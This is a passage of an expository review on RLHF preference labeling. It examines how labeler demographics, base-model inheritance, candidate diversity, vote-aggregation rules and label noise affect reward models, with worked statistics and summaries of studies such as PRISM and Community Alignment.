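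Groups can differ slightly on average even when group membership predicts individual labels poorly. In the example above, 40% of women and 35% of men call a response toxic. The best guess for any one person is "not toxic" whatever their gender, and gender accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in the labels. Yet replacing an all-female team with an all-male one would lower the share of "toxic" labels by five percentage points, and collecting more labels from men would not reverse the drop.

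Differences between individuals average out only if there are enough people. Suppose the share of responses that a woman calls toxic has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across women. Two teams of 20 women, hired in the same way, would typically differ by about 5 points, as much as the average woman differs from the average man in this example. Teams of 500 would typically differ by about 1 point. In a project like Anthropic's, where about 20 workers supplied most of the data, which people happen to be most active may matter as much as which groups they belong to, and a table of their demographics would not show this effect.

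### From a model's opinions back to its labelers

The claim that existing models get their leanings from their labelers draws heavily on a study of OpenAI's early models. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine language models questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models trained only to predict text gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback were closer to liberals, graduates and people with high incomes. One of these, text-davinci-003, often assigned nearly all its probability to one answer on questions that divided the public.

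Santurkar and colleagues pointed out that the shift fit what OpenAI had published about its InstructGPT labelers, who were mostly young and well educated. Their suspicion was reasonable but unproven. OpenAI's survey of 19 labelers did not cover politics or income, so nobody outside the company knows whether they would have counted as liberals in an American poll. The tuned models had also learned from example answers written by people, and the researchers' instructions and screening test had shaped the labels. Any of these could have moved the models in the same direction.

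In a later study, *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models, mostly with data gathered in 2024, on similar questions. A language model may refuse a survey question or change its answer with the wording, whereas a reward model scores every possible answer. Elle had each model score every answer to 493 of the Pew questions, converted the scores into percentages by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, and measured how close these percentages were to each group's actual answers.

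The seven models tended to match the same groups best, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings. The rankings were very similar for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), much less similar for ethnicity (0.30), and almost unrelated for citizenship (0.05). Overall, the models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education.

This result would be strange if reward models simply adopted their labelers' opinions, because most of the labelers in the published surveys had degrees. Human labelers also can't directly explain the leanings of Starling, one of the seven models, because it learned from AI feedback. The pattern looks more like the one Santurkar and colleagues found in models before any tuning, but Elle did not test what causes it.

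Part of it may come from how the match is measured. Suppose a reward model gives all four answers to a question the same score, so its percentages are 25, 25, 25 and 25. If one group's real answers split 40, 30, 20 and 10, the measure puts the match at 0.83. If another group is more united and splits 80, 10, 5 and 5, the match is only 0.62. A model with only weak preferences between answers will therefore seem to match the most divided groups best. Seven such models would produce the same ranking of groups even if they had no preferences in common. This would fit another of Elle's findings, that groups with more extreme political ideologies were among the worst matched, but testing it would require comparing each model's results with those of a model that scores all answers equally.

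Elle also tried telling the reward models whom to represent, for example by adding to the question that the respondent was born female. Most models matched the group better without this instruction. It made little difference either way, so a line in the prompt is not enough to replace a reward model's leanings, whatever their origin.

### How much comes from the base model?

A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, so it could keep that model's leanings even after training on comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

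They had ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma models, score a long list of one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They sorted the answers using a dictionary compiled by psychologists, which separates words about individual achievement ("success", "freedom") from words about relationships ("love", "family"). Across 27 versions of this question, the Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked relationship words lower. The pattern reversed in another 27 versions that asked for the worst thing. The difference was of medium size (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words, even before being tuned to follow instructions.

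Reward models from different developers differ in many ways, however, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model and used the same comparisons and training procedure for both, so only the base model differed. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed during the first third of training, then stayed roughly constant and never closed.

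The gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models largely disappeared with more training data, about 100,000 comparisons from another dataset. A third reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, preferred relationship words even more strongly than the Gemma model did, and the gap between it and the Llama model remained even with the most data the researchers tried. They also found a marked gap between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though with a method that deliberately preserves more of the base model.

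These tests cover single words and one contrast between values. We can't infer from them how the reward models would score two long answers to a question about a job offer abroad, where freedom and family might both come up. Commercial developers may also have enough comparisons to remove more of the base model's influence than academics can.

Still, there is reason to expect a reward model to inherit some leanings from its base model. Few comparisons make a labeler choose between freedom and love, so the training loss barely constrains how the reward model scores one against the other, and those scores depend largely on the base model. Labelers can correct a leaning only where the comparisons let them express a preference.

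The policy and the reward model often start from base models in the same family, so the same leaning can affect the final policy twice. For example, if the starting model is twice as likely to answer "love" as "freedom", and a reward model built on the same base scores "love" 0.2 higher, then with β = 0.1 the odds for "love" in the best possible policy are 2 × e^2, or about 15 to 1, even if no labeler ever compared the two words.

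The base model's influence makes it harder to attribute a reward model's leanings to its labelers. Suppose an auditor finds that a reward model built on Gemma favors relationships over achievement, then learns that most of its labelers were women with caring jobs. The same labels applied to Llama could have produced a reward model that leaned more toward achievement, and the auditor would then have missed the influence that the Gemma model seemed to show.

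The labels did move the two reward models toward each other as they trained on the same comparisons. The Gemma one raised its scores for words such as "choice", and the Llama one for words such as "families". But the labels did not make the models agree completely.

### Leanings that neither labels nor base models explain

Some leanings may come from neither source. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models, 16 of them dedicated reward models. In one test, the models chose between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a short text. On gender, 12 of the 16 reward models significantly preferred the stereotype, and none preferred the opposite. On race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven the opposite.

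Another test compared sentences that differed only in a pronoun, and the reward models did not consistently favor one gender. Six scored the male version higher, four scored the female version higher, and six had no clear preference. Among the five models that the researchers studied closely, Skywork's scored the male version higher in 73% of cases and Eurus scored the female version higher in 65%, although the five were trained on partly overlapping comparisons. A third model, INF-ORM, used data derived from Skywork's and a base model from the same Llama family, but had no significant preference. It is much larger than Skywork's model, and its developers trained it differently. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that this kind of gender preference is largely an accident of individual training runs.

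The preference also depends on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to complete the sentence, Skywork's model chose the male version in 61% of cases instead of 73%. An auditor who used only one test with one wording could easily report a leaning that another test would not confirm, and then try to trace it to the labelers.

The base model also seems to affect racial and religious stereotyping. Reward models that do well on a general benchmark tend to avoid these stereotypes, but this link disappears among models from the same family. Family predicted stereotype avoidance better than the benchmark score did. This evidence is weaker than the controlled experiment with Llama and Gemma, because it comes from existing models that also differ in their data and training.

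### What would show that labelers caused a leaning

Together, these studies indicate that labels from different people can produce measurably different models when everything else stays the same, at least on provocative material about gender. The effects that Ali and colleagues found are small compared with those of some routine technical choices. It is still unclear how much of these effects comes from group membership and how much from the particular people and responses in each sample. The evidence does not justify inferring labelers' politics or values from those of a deployed model.

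A convincing test would start from one base model and one set of comparisons, and have two groups label every comparison. Two random samples from the same group would also label them all, to show how much difference to expect from chance alone. After a model was trained on each set of labels, members of both groups would judge the models without knowing which was which. Any company that already pays for hundreds of thousands of labels could run this test. Outsiders can run it only on open models, not on commercial models whose comparisons and labelers are secret.

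How a developer can change a model's leaning depends on where the leaning came from. New labelers can correct one that came from the old labelers. If it came from the base model, new labelers may give much the same answers as the old ones and leave it in place, unless the developer also shows them conversations in which the leaning makes a difference.

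## What can a more representative panel fix?

A developer who wants representative labelers first has to decide whom they should represent. That could be the product's current users, all adults in the countries where the company sells it, or everyone its answers affect. In one recent project, Meta matched a survey to the adult population of five countries but tried to match the labelers for its training data to people there who already used generative AI.

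The right panel also depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labelers. In the extension role, they apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. In the evidence role, they help the designers learn something, such as a fact or a community's opinion. In the authority role, they decide on the public's behalf, and the designers have reason to follow the decision even when they disagree.

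| Role | Who should label | Should labelers agree? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Yes, with the designers | Should the model sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Yes, if they are tracking the same fact | Is this medication dose correct? |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | Not necessarily | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? |
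| Authority | A random, representative group | Not necessarily | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT mainly as extension, because OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and favored applicants who agreed with them. On that reading, the labeling team did not need to resemble the public. A problem arises if a company presents such a team's choices as the public's. Coyne warns that this can appear to shift responsibility for a system's harms away from the designers, even though they kept control.

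When a developer screens labelers for agreement with its staff, the panel loses the independence that would give it any authority, so adding demographic quotas can't turn the screened team into a public jury.

A representative panel has each group in the same proportion as the population, while a diverse one covers a wide range of people, possibly with some groups deliberately overrepresented. A developer who wants to learn what the public thinks of a chatbot's travel advice needs a representative panel. But fifty wheelchair users are more useful than the handful in a proportional sample for finding out how the advice could go wrong for them.

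### Quotas, weights and a reward gap of zero

A developer can make a panel representative by recruiting to quotas, or by keeping the existing labelers and giving some labels more weight. Suppose 70% of labelers belong to group A and 30% to group B, while the population is split evenly between the two. When they compare two responses, members of A choose response 1 with probability 0.8, and members of B choose it with probability 0.2. If every label counts equally, the share for response 1 is

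0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

and the reward gap is ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49.

To weight the labels, the developer divides each group's share of the population by its share of the labelers. Each label from A then counts 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 times, and each label from B counts 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67 times. The share becomes

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

and the gap is 0. A panel recruited half from each group would give the same result on average.

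The weighted reward model gives the two responses the same score, which matches neither group's preferences. With labels from group A alone, it would have scored response 1 higher by 1.39, and with labels from group B alone, it would have scored response 2 higher by the same amount.

With β = 0.1, the unweighted gap would multiply the odds of response 1 by about 134 in the best possible policy. A gap of 0 leaves the odds where the starting model had them. If that model favored response 1 by four to one, the trained policy will too, and group B will usually get the response it likes less despite having an equal say. To satisfy both groups, the policy would need information about who is asking or a third response that both accept.

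Weighting also makes the data less informative. By the effective-sample formula used earlier for very active workers, 1,000 weighted labels in this example are worth about 840 equally weighted ones. If group B supplied only 5% of the labels, each would count 10 times, and the 1,000 labels would be worth about 190. Those 50 labels would carry half the weight, so a few careless or unusual people in group B could change the result. Weighting also assumes that the members of B who took the job think like those who didn't.

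### What happened when researchers tried it

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, made the first large attempt to collect preferences from a wide range of people and record who gave each one. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, including British and American samples matched to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Participants talked to 21 language models, now long out of date, about subjects they chose, and the researchers encouraged them to discuss their values or controversial topics. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, so the wages came to only about £16,000.

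Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to simulate what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups of 10 to 100 people, found the model each group rated highest, and checked how well it suited other participants. Larger groups tended to pick better models. In the American sample, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population than representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white people seemed to make slightly different trade-offs, raising the average rating across the whole population but leaving non-white participants worse off.

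No choice of group could satisfy everyone. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being someone's favorite when shown with three others. The groups in these simulations chose among finished models, though, and a reward model trained on a group's labels could behave differently.

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained models on the PRISM data. They borrowed sortition, the selection of people by lot, from citizens' assemblies. They set quotas to match US adults on seven traits: age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 of the 1,394 people with usable data. They drew one such panel by a lottery designed to make the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible.

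They then trained several versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, including one on the panel's comparisons, one on everyone's comparisons, and one on everyone's comparisons weighted by each person's chance of joining the panel. An AI judge ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 principles, which about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. The panel's model beat the unweighted model trained on everyone's comparisons 61.8% of the time. The weighted model beat that same unweighted model only 52.0% of the time.

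The difference between those two results is puzzling because Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted training objective equals the average of the panel objective over all the panels the lottery might draw. If better representation explained the panel's success, weighting should have achieved much of it too. The panel they drew may have done better than the average panel by chance. Its members also supplied only 5,737 pairs instead of 57,750, and because every model trained for the same number of steps, the panel's model saw each pair about 20 times rather than twice. That model stayed ahead when the researchers shortened its training, so the extra repetition is probably not the whole explanation. The main comparison does not include a randomly chosen panel of 145, which would show how much of the gain came from the quotas.

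Even the small gain from weighting is hard to attribute to the demographic correction. The weighted version also removed the extra influence of people who had supplied more comparisons, and that alone might have helped.

The quotas were also looser than they sound. Only 56 of the 145 panelists took part from the United States, so a divorced British Catholic could count toward the same quotas as a divorced American Catholic. Each quota covered only one trait, so a panel could have the right number of women and the right number of people over 60 without including a woman over 60.

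### How the reward model counts the votes

Even a perfectly representative panel does not settle which response will get the highest reward. That also depends on how training combines the votes, a problem that belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. When every response meets every other equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda scores, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the voting rule in the 18th century:

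Borda(y) = average over rival responses y′ of P(y preferred to y′)

This is because the training loss is lowest only when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so a response with more wins needs a higher reward.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats each other color three votes to two. But across all the comparisons, red wins seven times, blue six times and green twice, so red has the highest Borda score.

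Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these votes gives red a reward about 0.31 higher than blue's. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people would choose red over blue, when 60% choose blue. If green is removed, blue leads by 0.41, although no voter's preference between red and blue has changed. The model can make this error even if the five voters are a perfect sample of the population.

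*Jackpot!* treats red's victory as counterintuitive, but it can be defended because nobody ranks red last, while two people rank blue last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says the Borda rule favors consensus candidates and smooths over sharp disagreement. That may suit a general assistant on some questions, but it is a choice about fairness, and recruiting a more representative panel doesn't settle it.

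The result also requires a reward model that can give any response any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the ranking from such a model respects unanimous preferences but can go against the majority's, as it does with red and blue.

RLHF is less like an election than this example suggests. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that voters usually choose from a fixed list of candidates, whereas each labeler sees only a few of an unlimited number of possible responses. Even if a panel is representative, the one person who labels a particular comparison may not be. A representative panel therefore helps only to the extent that the reward model correctly combines labels from similar comparisons.

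Pairwise choices can also hide the groups that a developer wants to balance, because the same split in choices can have several causes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that identifying the mixture of labelers requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise preferences. Demographic records help only if the recorded groups are the ones that disagree, which is uncertain because demographics are only weakly linked to individual labels.

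### When the candidate responses are too alike

Unlike the supporters of blue, labelers often can't vote for what they want, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025), the paper on Meta's Community Alignment project. The responses labelers compare are often so similar that they don't differ on anything the labelers disagree about.

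The project began with a survey of 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests, such as for a wedding toast or help talking to a parent, and chose among four responses. One was a default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3, and the researchers had selected the other three to vary in the values they expressed.

Most of the requests tested one of two contrasts that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in worldwide surveys of values. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy, tolerance, taking part in decisions). People within each country differed widely on both, with little difference between countries.

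Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. Nearly all of the models' English answers leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of the human preference scores fell within the range these answers covered.

The 41% figure covers only the times participants chose something other than the default Llama answer, because the main analysis left out every choice of the default. They picked the default 61% of the time in the United States and 35% of the time in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Many people were therefore happy with the usual kind of answer, so the figure does not mean that 59% disliked what the models wrote. When the researchers put the default answers back in, preferences leaned toward self-expression, but a sizable part of each country's sample still favored survival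 values.

Labels can teach a reward model less when the candidate responses are similar. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, and both candidate responses offer secular condolences. A religious labeler can say which is warmer or better written, but not that an appeal to faith would have been more comforting. The reward model's preference between religious and secular responses then comes from the base model or from other conversations. Recruiting more religious labelers, or giving their labels more weight, would not supply the missing comparison.

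Developers usually generate candidate responses independently, so uncommon views rarely appear among them. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, a set of four responses contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.96^4, or about 15%. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of about 15% across models for traditional values and 30% for survival values. Making word choice more random did not reliably make the values more varied.

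Their solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. To do this, they asked a single model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four independent answers from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" The set written at once also included a suggestion to spend five minutes on the task first.

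To test whether this variety helps training, the researchers took the opening prompts from PRISM and created three sets of candidate responses. They replaced the human labels with those of an AI judge that always favored a particular value, such as tradition. The same judge then compared each trained model with the original. These are the win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, where 50% means no change:

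| Value favored in the labels | Independent responses, one model | Independent responses, 21 models | Negatively correlated responses, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The judge was always consistent about which value to favor, so the choice of labelers can't explain the weak results in the first two columns. Using responses from 21 models helped much less than asking one model for varied responses. The advantage of asking for variety held across four training methods and two model sizes, with one exception. When the smaller model was only given examples in its prompt, the original PRISM responses steered it toward survival values more effectively.

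This is good evidence that similar candidates prevent labels from having much effect. There is less evidence that varied candidates would produce a model people like better, because no human judged the trained models. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge testing the benefit on only these two contrasts.

The method still misses views that the model writing the candidates cannot produce or describes badly. Developers also prefer to label the policy's normal output, and these candidates are less like it. For example, a reward model may learn that some people value a religious condolence, but reinforcement learning cannot reinforce that response if the policy never generates it.

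### What a broad panel costs

Meta used negatively correlated sampling to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement directly instead of inferring it from similar comparisons.

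The supplier paid labelers $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Quality control relied partly on attention tests, in which only one response was related to the request.

Even with Meta's resources, recruitment fell short of the targets. Many people over 55 struggled with the labeling software and needed help by video call. In India 69% of the labelers were men. Labelers needed some English because the instructions were in English and the staff who checked their written explanations had to be able to read them. This requirement excluded many of the people the Hindi and Portuguese data should represent. Some of the 21 models also gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English.

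Zhang and colleagues set aside 39% of the labelers to get a subset of 2,215 people who roughly matched their targets for age, gender and ethnicity. They could not also balance education. Among the Americans in this subset, 41% had at least some graduate education, and only 9% had gone no further than secondary school.

Balancing the labelers on three traits did not balance them politically. Among all the American labelers, 33% leaned left and 17% leaned right, compared with 34% and 15% in the balanced subset.

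Even a well-recruited panel can have too few members of a small group to estimate the group's views precisely. A panel of 2,000 will include about 20 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. If the group is evenly divided on a question, the panel's estimate of its view will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. A developer can recruit extra members of the group and give each of them less weight in the overall result. This improves the estimate of the group's view without giving the group more influence over the reward.

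That influence is tiny. Suppose all members of the 1% group prefer response 2, and the rest of the population prefers response 1 by 60% to 40%. Counting the group correctly reduces the reward gap from 0.41 to 0.38, so the policy will still favor response 1. To protect such a group, the developer must change the rule for combining labels. Coyne cites a method by Ramesh and colleagues (2024) that gives priority to the groups a model serves worst. The method deliberately departs from proportional representation, and the developer has to decide which groups qualify.

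### When popularity is the wrong standard

For some questions, the right answer doesn't depend on what most people prefer. If a patient asks how much of a drug is safe, a representative sample of the public may well prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one. Kirk and colleagues raise a related worry that people's preferences may conflict with their own interests. Some participants wanted chatbots to seem more human, despite evidence that this can cause harm.

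Adding labelers may make factual errors worse, even if the panel is perfectly representative. Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes, applies when people judge independently and are all equally likely to be right. Under those conditions, the majority of a 101-person panel is right about 98% of the time if each person has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance, perhaps because of a common misconception.

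Coyne proposes using different panels for different kinds of questions. Pharmacists can supply evidence about the dose, a sample of the community can supply evidence about what is offensive, and a panel with authority can settle political questions on which reasonable people disagree. Many safety questions would need to be split in the same way. Whether an answer would help someone make a dangerous chemical is a factual question for experts. The public has a stronger claim to be heard on how much useful help with chemistry it should give up to reduce that risk, because that is a question of values.

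*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) draws on the philosophy of science to argue that a varied panel can also help get facts right, because people in different social positions notice different errors. Its example is primatology, where researchers emphasized males' part in forming social hierarchies and overlooked the active role of females until more women entered the field. The paper also argues that letting values influence judgments need not destroy objectivity, since comparing perspectives can expose assumptions that a uniform group would share.

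This is a strong argument for variety among people who know something about the question, but a weaker one for settling factual questions by majority vote. If one nurse in a panel of 100 labelers notices that a dose is unsafe for children, the answer should change even if the other 99 missed it, but in ordinary preference data the nurse's judgment counts for only 1% of the vote.

Separate panels still have to train one policy. Suppose the pharmacists' reward model scores the correct answer 1 point higher than a reassuring wrong one, while the public's scores the wrong answer 3 points higher. If the developer adds the scores, the wrong answer gets the higher total. To reverse that, the pharmacists' score must count more than three times as much as the public's. Coyne does not say how to set such weights, and notes that they again raise the question of whether the designers, the experts or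 the public should choose.

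## How many preference labels are wrong?

Even well-chosen labelers make some labeling errors, meaning choices they would not have made with enough time, care and information. A dataset records only the label, so counting the errors requires other evidence about what the labeler would have chosen on reflection, or about which response was better.

Many comparisons have no single right answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and a labeler can sensibly choose either. Other comparisons have a clear answer. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) describes one from HH-RLHF in which a user who has had a few drinks asks about driving. One response recommends a bus or an Uber, but the labeler chose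 the other, which suggests trying to drive first as a test. Most datasets contain both kinds of comparison without labeling them as such, so any error rate depends on which comparisons the person counting treats as having a clear answer.

### What agreement between labelers can show

Agreement is the easiest to measure because it requires only a second label for the same comparison. In the early RLHF projects mentioned above, agreement ranged from about 63% to 77%. Bai and colleagues measured the lowest rate, which was for agreement between Anthropic's workers and researchers, on so few comparisons that chance could have moved it by five points either way.

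Suppose that everyone would choose the same response on reflection, and that each label is independently wrong with probability ε. Two labels agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

An agreement rate of 63% then implies that 25% of labels are wrong, and a rate of 77% implies 13%. But suppose nobody makes mistakes, and in every comparison 75% of people prefer one response and 25% prefer the other. Two labelers will agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25², which is also about 63%. So we can't tell from this agreement rate alone whether a quarter of the labels are wrong or none are.

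The estimated error rate also depends on who the second labeler is. If Anthropic's researchers were always right, its workers were wrong 37% of the time, not 25%. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that human labelers agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time and a group of AI labelers did so about 64% of the time, but experts also make mistakes and have their own tastes. Agreement can also hide errors, such as when labelers all choose a worse answer because it is longer.

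Some disagreement between labelers comes from the question they are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The overall question probably left each person to decide how much safety should count, and careful people can disagree about that.

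Raw agreement rates are hard to compare across tasks because people sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When people choose each of two options equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so 63% agreement gives a kappa of 0.26 and 77% gives 0.54. If labels lie on a scale, such as one from "A is much better" to "B is much better", researchers often use quadratically weighted kappa, which counts each disagreement by the square of its size. A three-step disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-step disagreement.

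Zhang, Wang and colleagues report weighted kappas for two datasets whose prompts came mostly from real users. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, and kappa was 0.268. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5 in about 12,000 pairs, and kappa for the differences between scores was 0.389. Labelers disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving aside pairs on which everyone was indifferent or nearly so. Although HelpSteer2 had the higher kappa, it had more pairs in which each response had at least one labeler who strongly preferred it (15%, compared with 11% in MultiPref). The usual public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out many of these pairs because its makers removed those with the most disagreement.

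To find out why people had disagreed, the researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned each one or more causes. These are the main ones:

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the answer is | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
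| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row is the closest to labeling error, since one labeler may have noticed a false statement that another missed. Multiplying it by the share of pairs with disagreement gives between 5% and 6% of all pairs in both datasets. This figure is rough because some labelers may have seen the mistake and thought it unimportant, and because it excludes pairs in which everybody missed the mistake.

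Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between labelers reflects their preferences, and that over 75% of it involves factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. They are probably right that disagreement is not all noise, though it is often treated that way. But they inferred the causes from the responses rather than asking the labelers, and their list of causes doesn't include carelessness. Two responses nearly always differ in length or layout, so an accidental click on the shorter one can easily be mistaken for a preference for brevity.

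### Does the same person give the same answer twice?

Differing values can explain why two people disagree, but not why one person gives conflicting answers to the same question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such conflicts in PRISM, the survey of 1,500 chatbot users described above, and in PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared each person's ratings on pairs of similar prompts, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

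Neither figure is an error rate. The person had rated the same response twice in only 65 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs. In the other 71, people gave different scores to different responses, as they had been asked to do. Ghafouri and colleagues also report a rate of 55% for a far larger set of PRISM pairs. That rate is almost the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones, which suggests that most of these pairs are also different responses to one prompt.

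The PluriHarms figure has a similar flaw. All 673 pairs of ratings come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven. In one pair, for example, the first prompt asks how a school records students' grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps on them. People who rated the second more than 15 points higher agreed with the researchers but still counted as inconsistent. About 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs are of this kind.

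According to the researchers, the remaining three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, yet a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Even these pairs may not have been equivalent, since the two reactor prompts had average ratings of 80 and 65, so many people apparently saw a difference.

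The most convincing cases are 44 in PRISM in which one person gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 89 and 15 to an accurate answer about burying a geocache. A third gave 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the user's question. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases can't show how common such inconsistency is.

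Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers people give when they have no opinion. If a labeler doesn't care which greeting is used, more time won't reveal a preference. When such a labeler is forced to choose, the label is effectively random, so a contradicting label from a second labeler or a strong AI judge reveals neither an error nor a real disagreement.

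It is also unclear how much of this inconsistency would affect comparisons. A person who rates a response 90 one day and 60 the next will still choose it both times over a response they rate 40.

Inconsistent labelers may lean in one direction, which would matter more than how inconsistent they are. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the labelers rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and leaving out the inconsistent labelers changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But labelers counted as consistent if their ratings varied little across prompts on the same theme, after an adjustment for how each person used the scale. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild requests from serious ones could therefore look inconsistent.

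### What statistical flags can show

Most datasets contain no repeated items, so researchers often use software to find suspicious labels. A popular tool is Cleanlab, which uses a model trained on one part of the data to predict the labels in the rest, so the model is never tested on labels it was trained on. Cleanlab then compares each prediction with the model's average confidence for that label. Suppose the model gives responses labeled "good" a 70% chance of being good, on average. If it gives a response labeled "bad" an 80% chance of being good, Cleanlab flags that label.

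Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab on five well-known datasets:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

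The table's count of 321,600 for HH-RLHF is exactly twice the dataset's 160,800 training comparisons, so the tool probably checked each response separately, treating "chosen" as good and "rejected" as bad. But labelers said only which of two responses was better, and the better one could still be poor. Even a model that judged each response perfectly would contradict many correct labels, so the table's 39% is probably not the share of HH-RLHF's labels that are wrong.

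Under this arrangement, half of the responses carry each label, so a model guessing at random would disagree with about half of the labels. The 47.8% disagreement rate for SHP, a collection of Reddit comments with preferences inferred from users' votes, may therefore mean only that the model learned almost nothing about which comments were popular.

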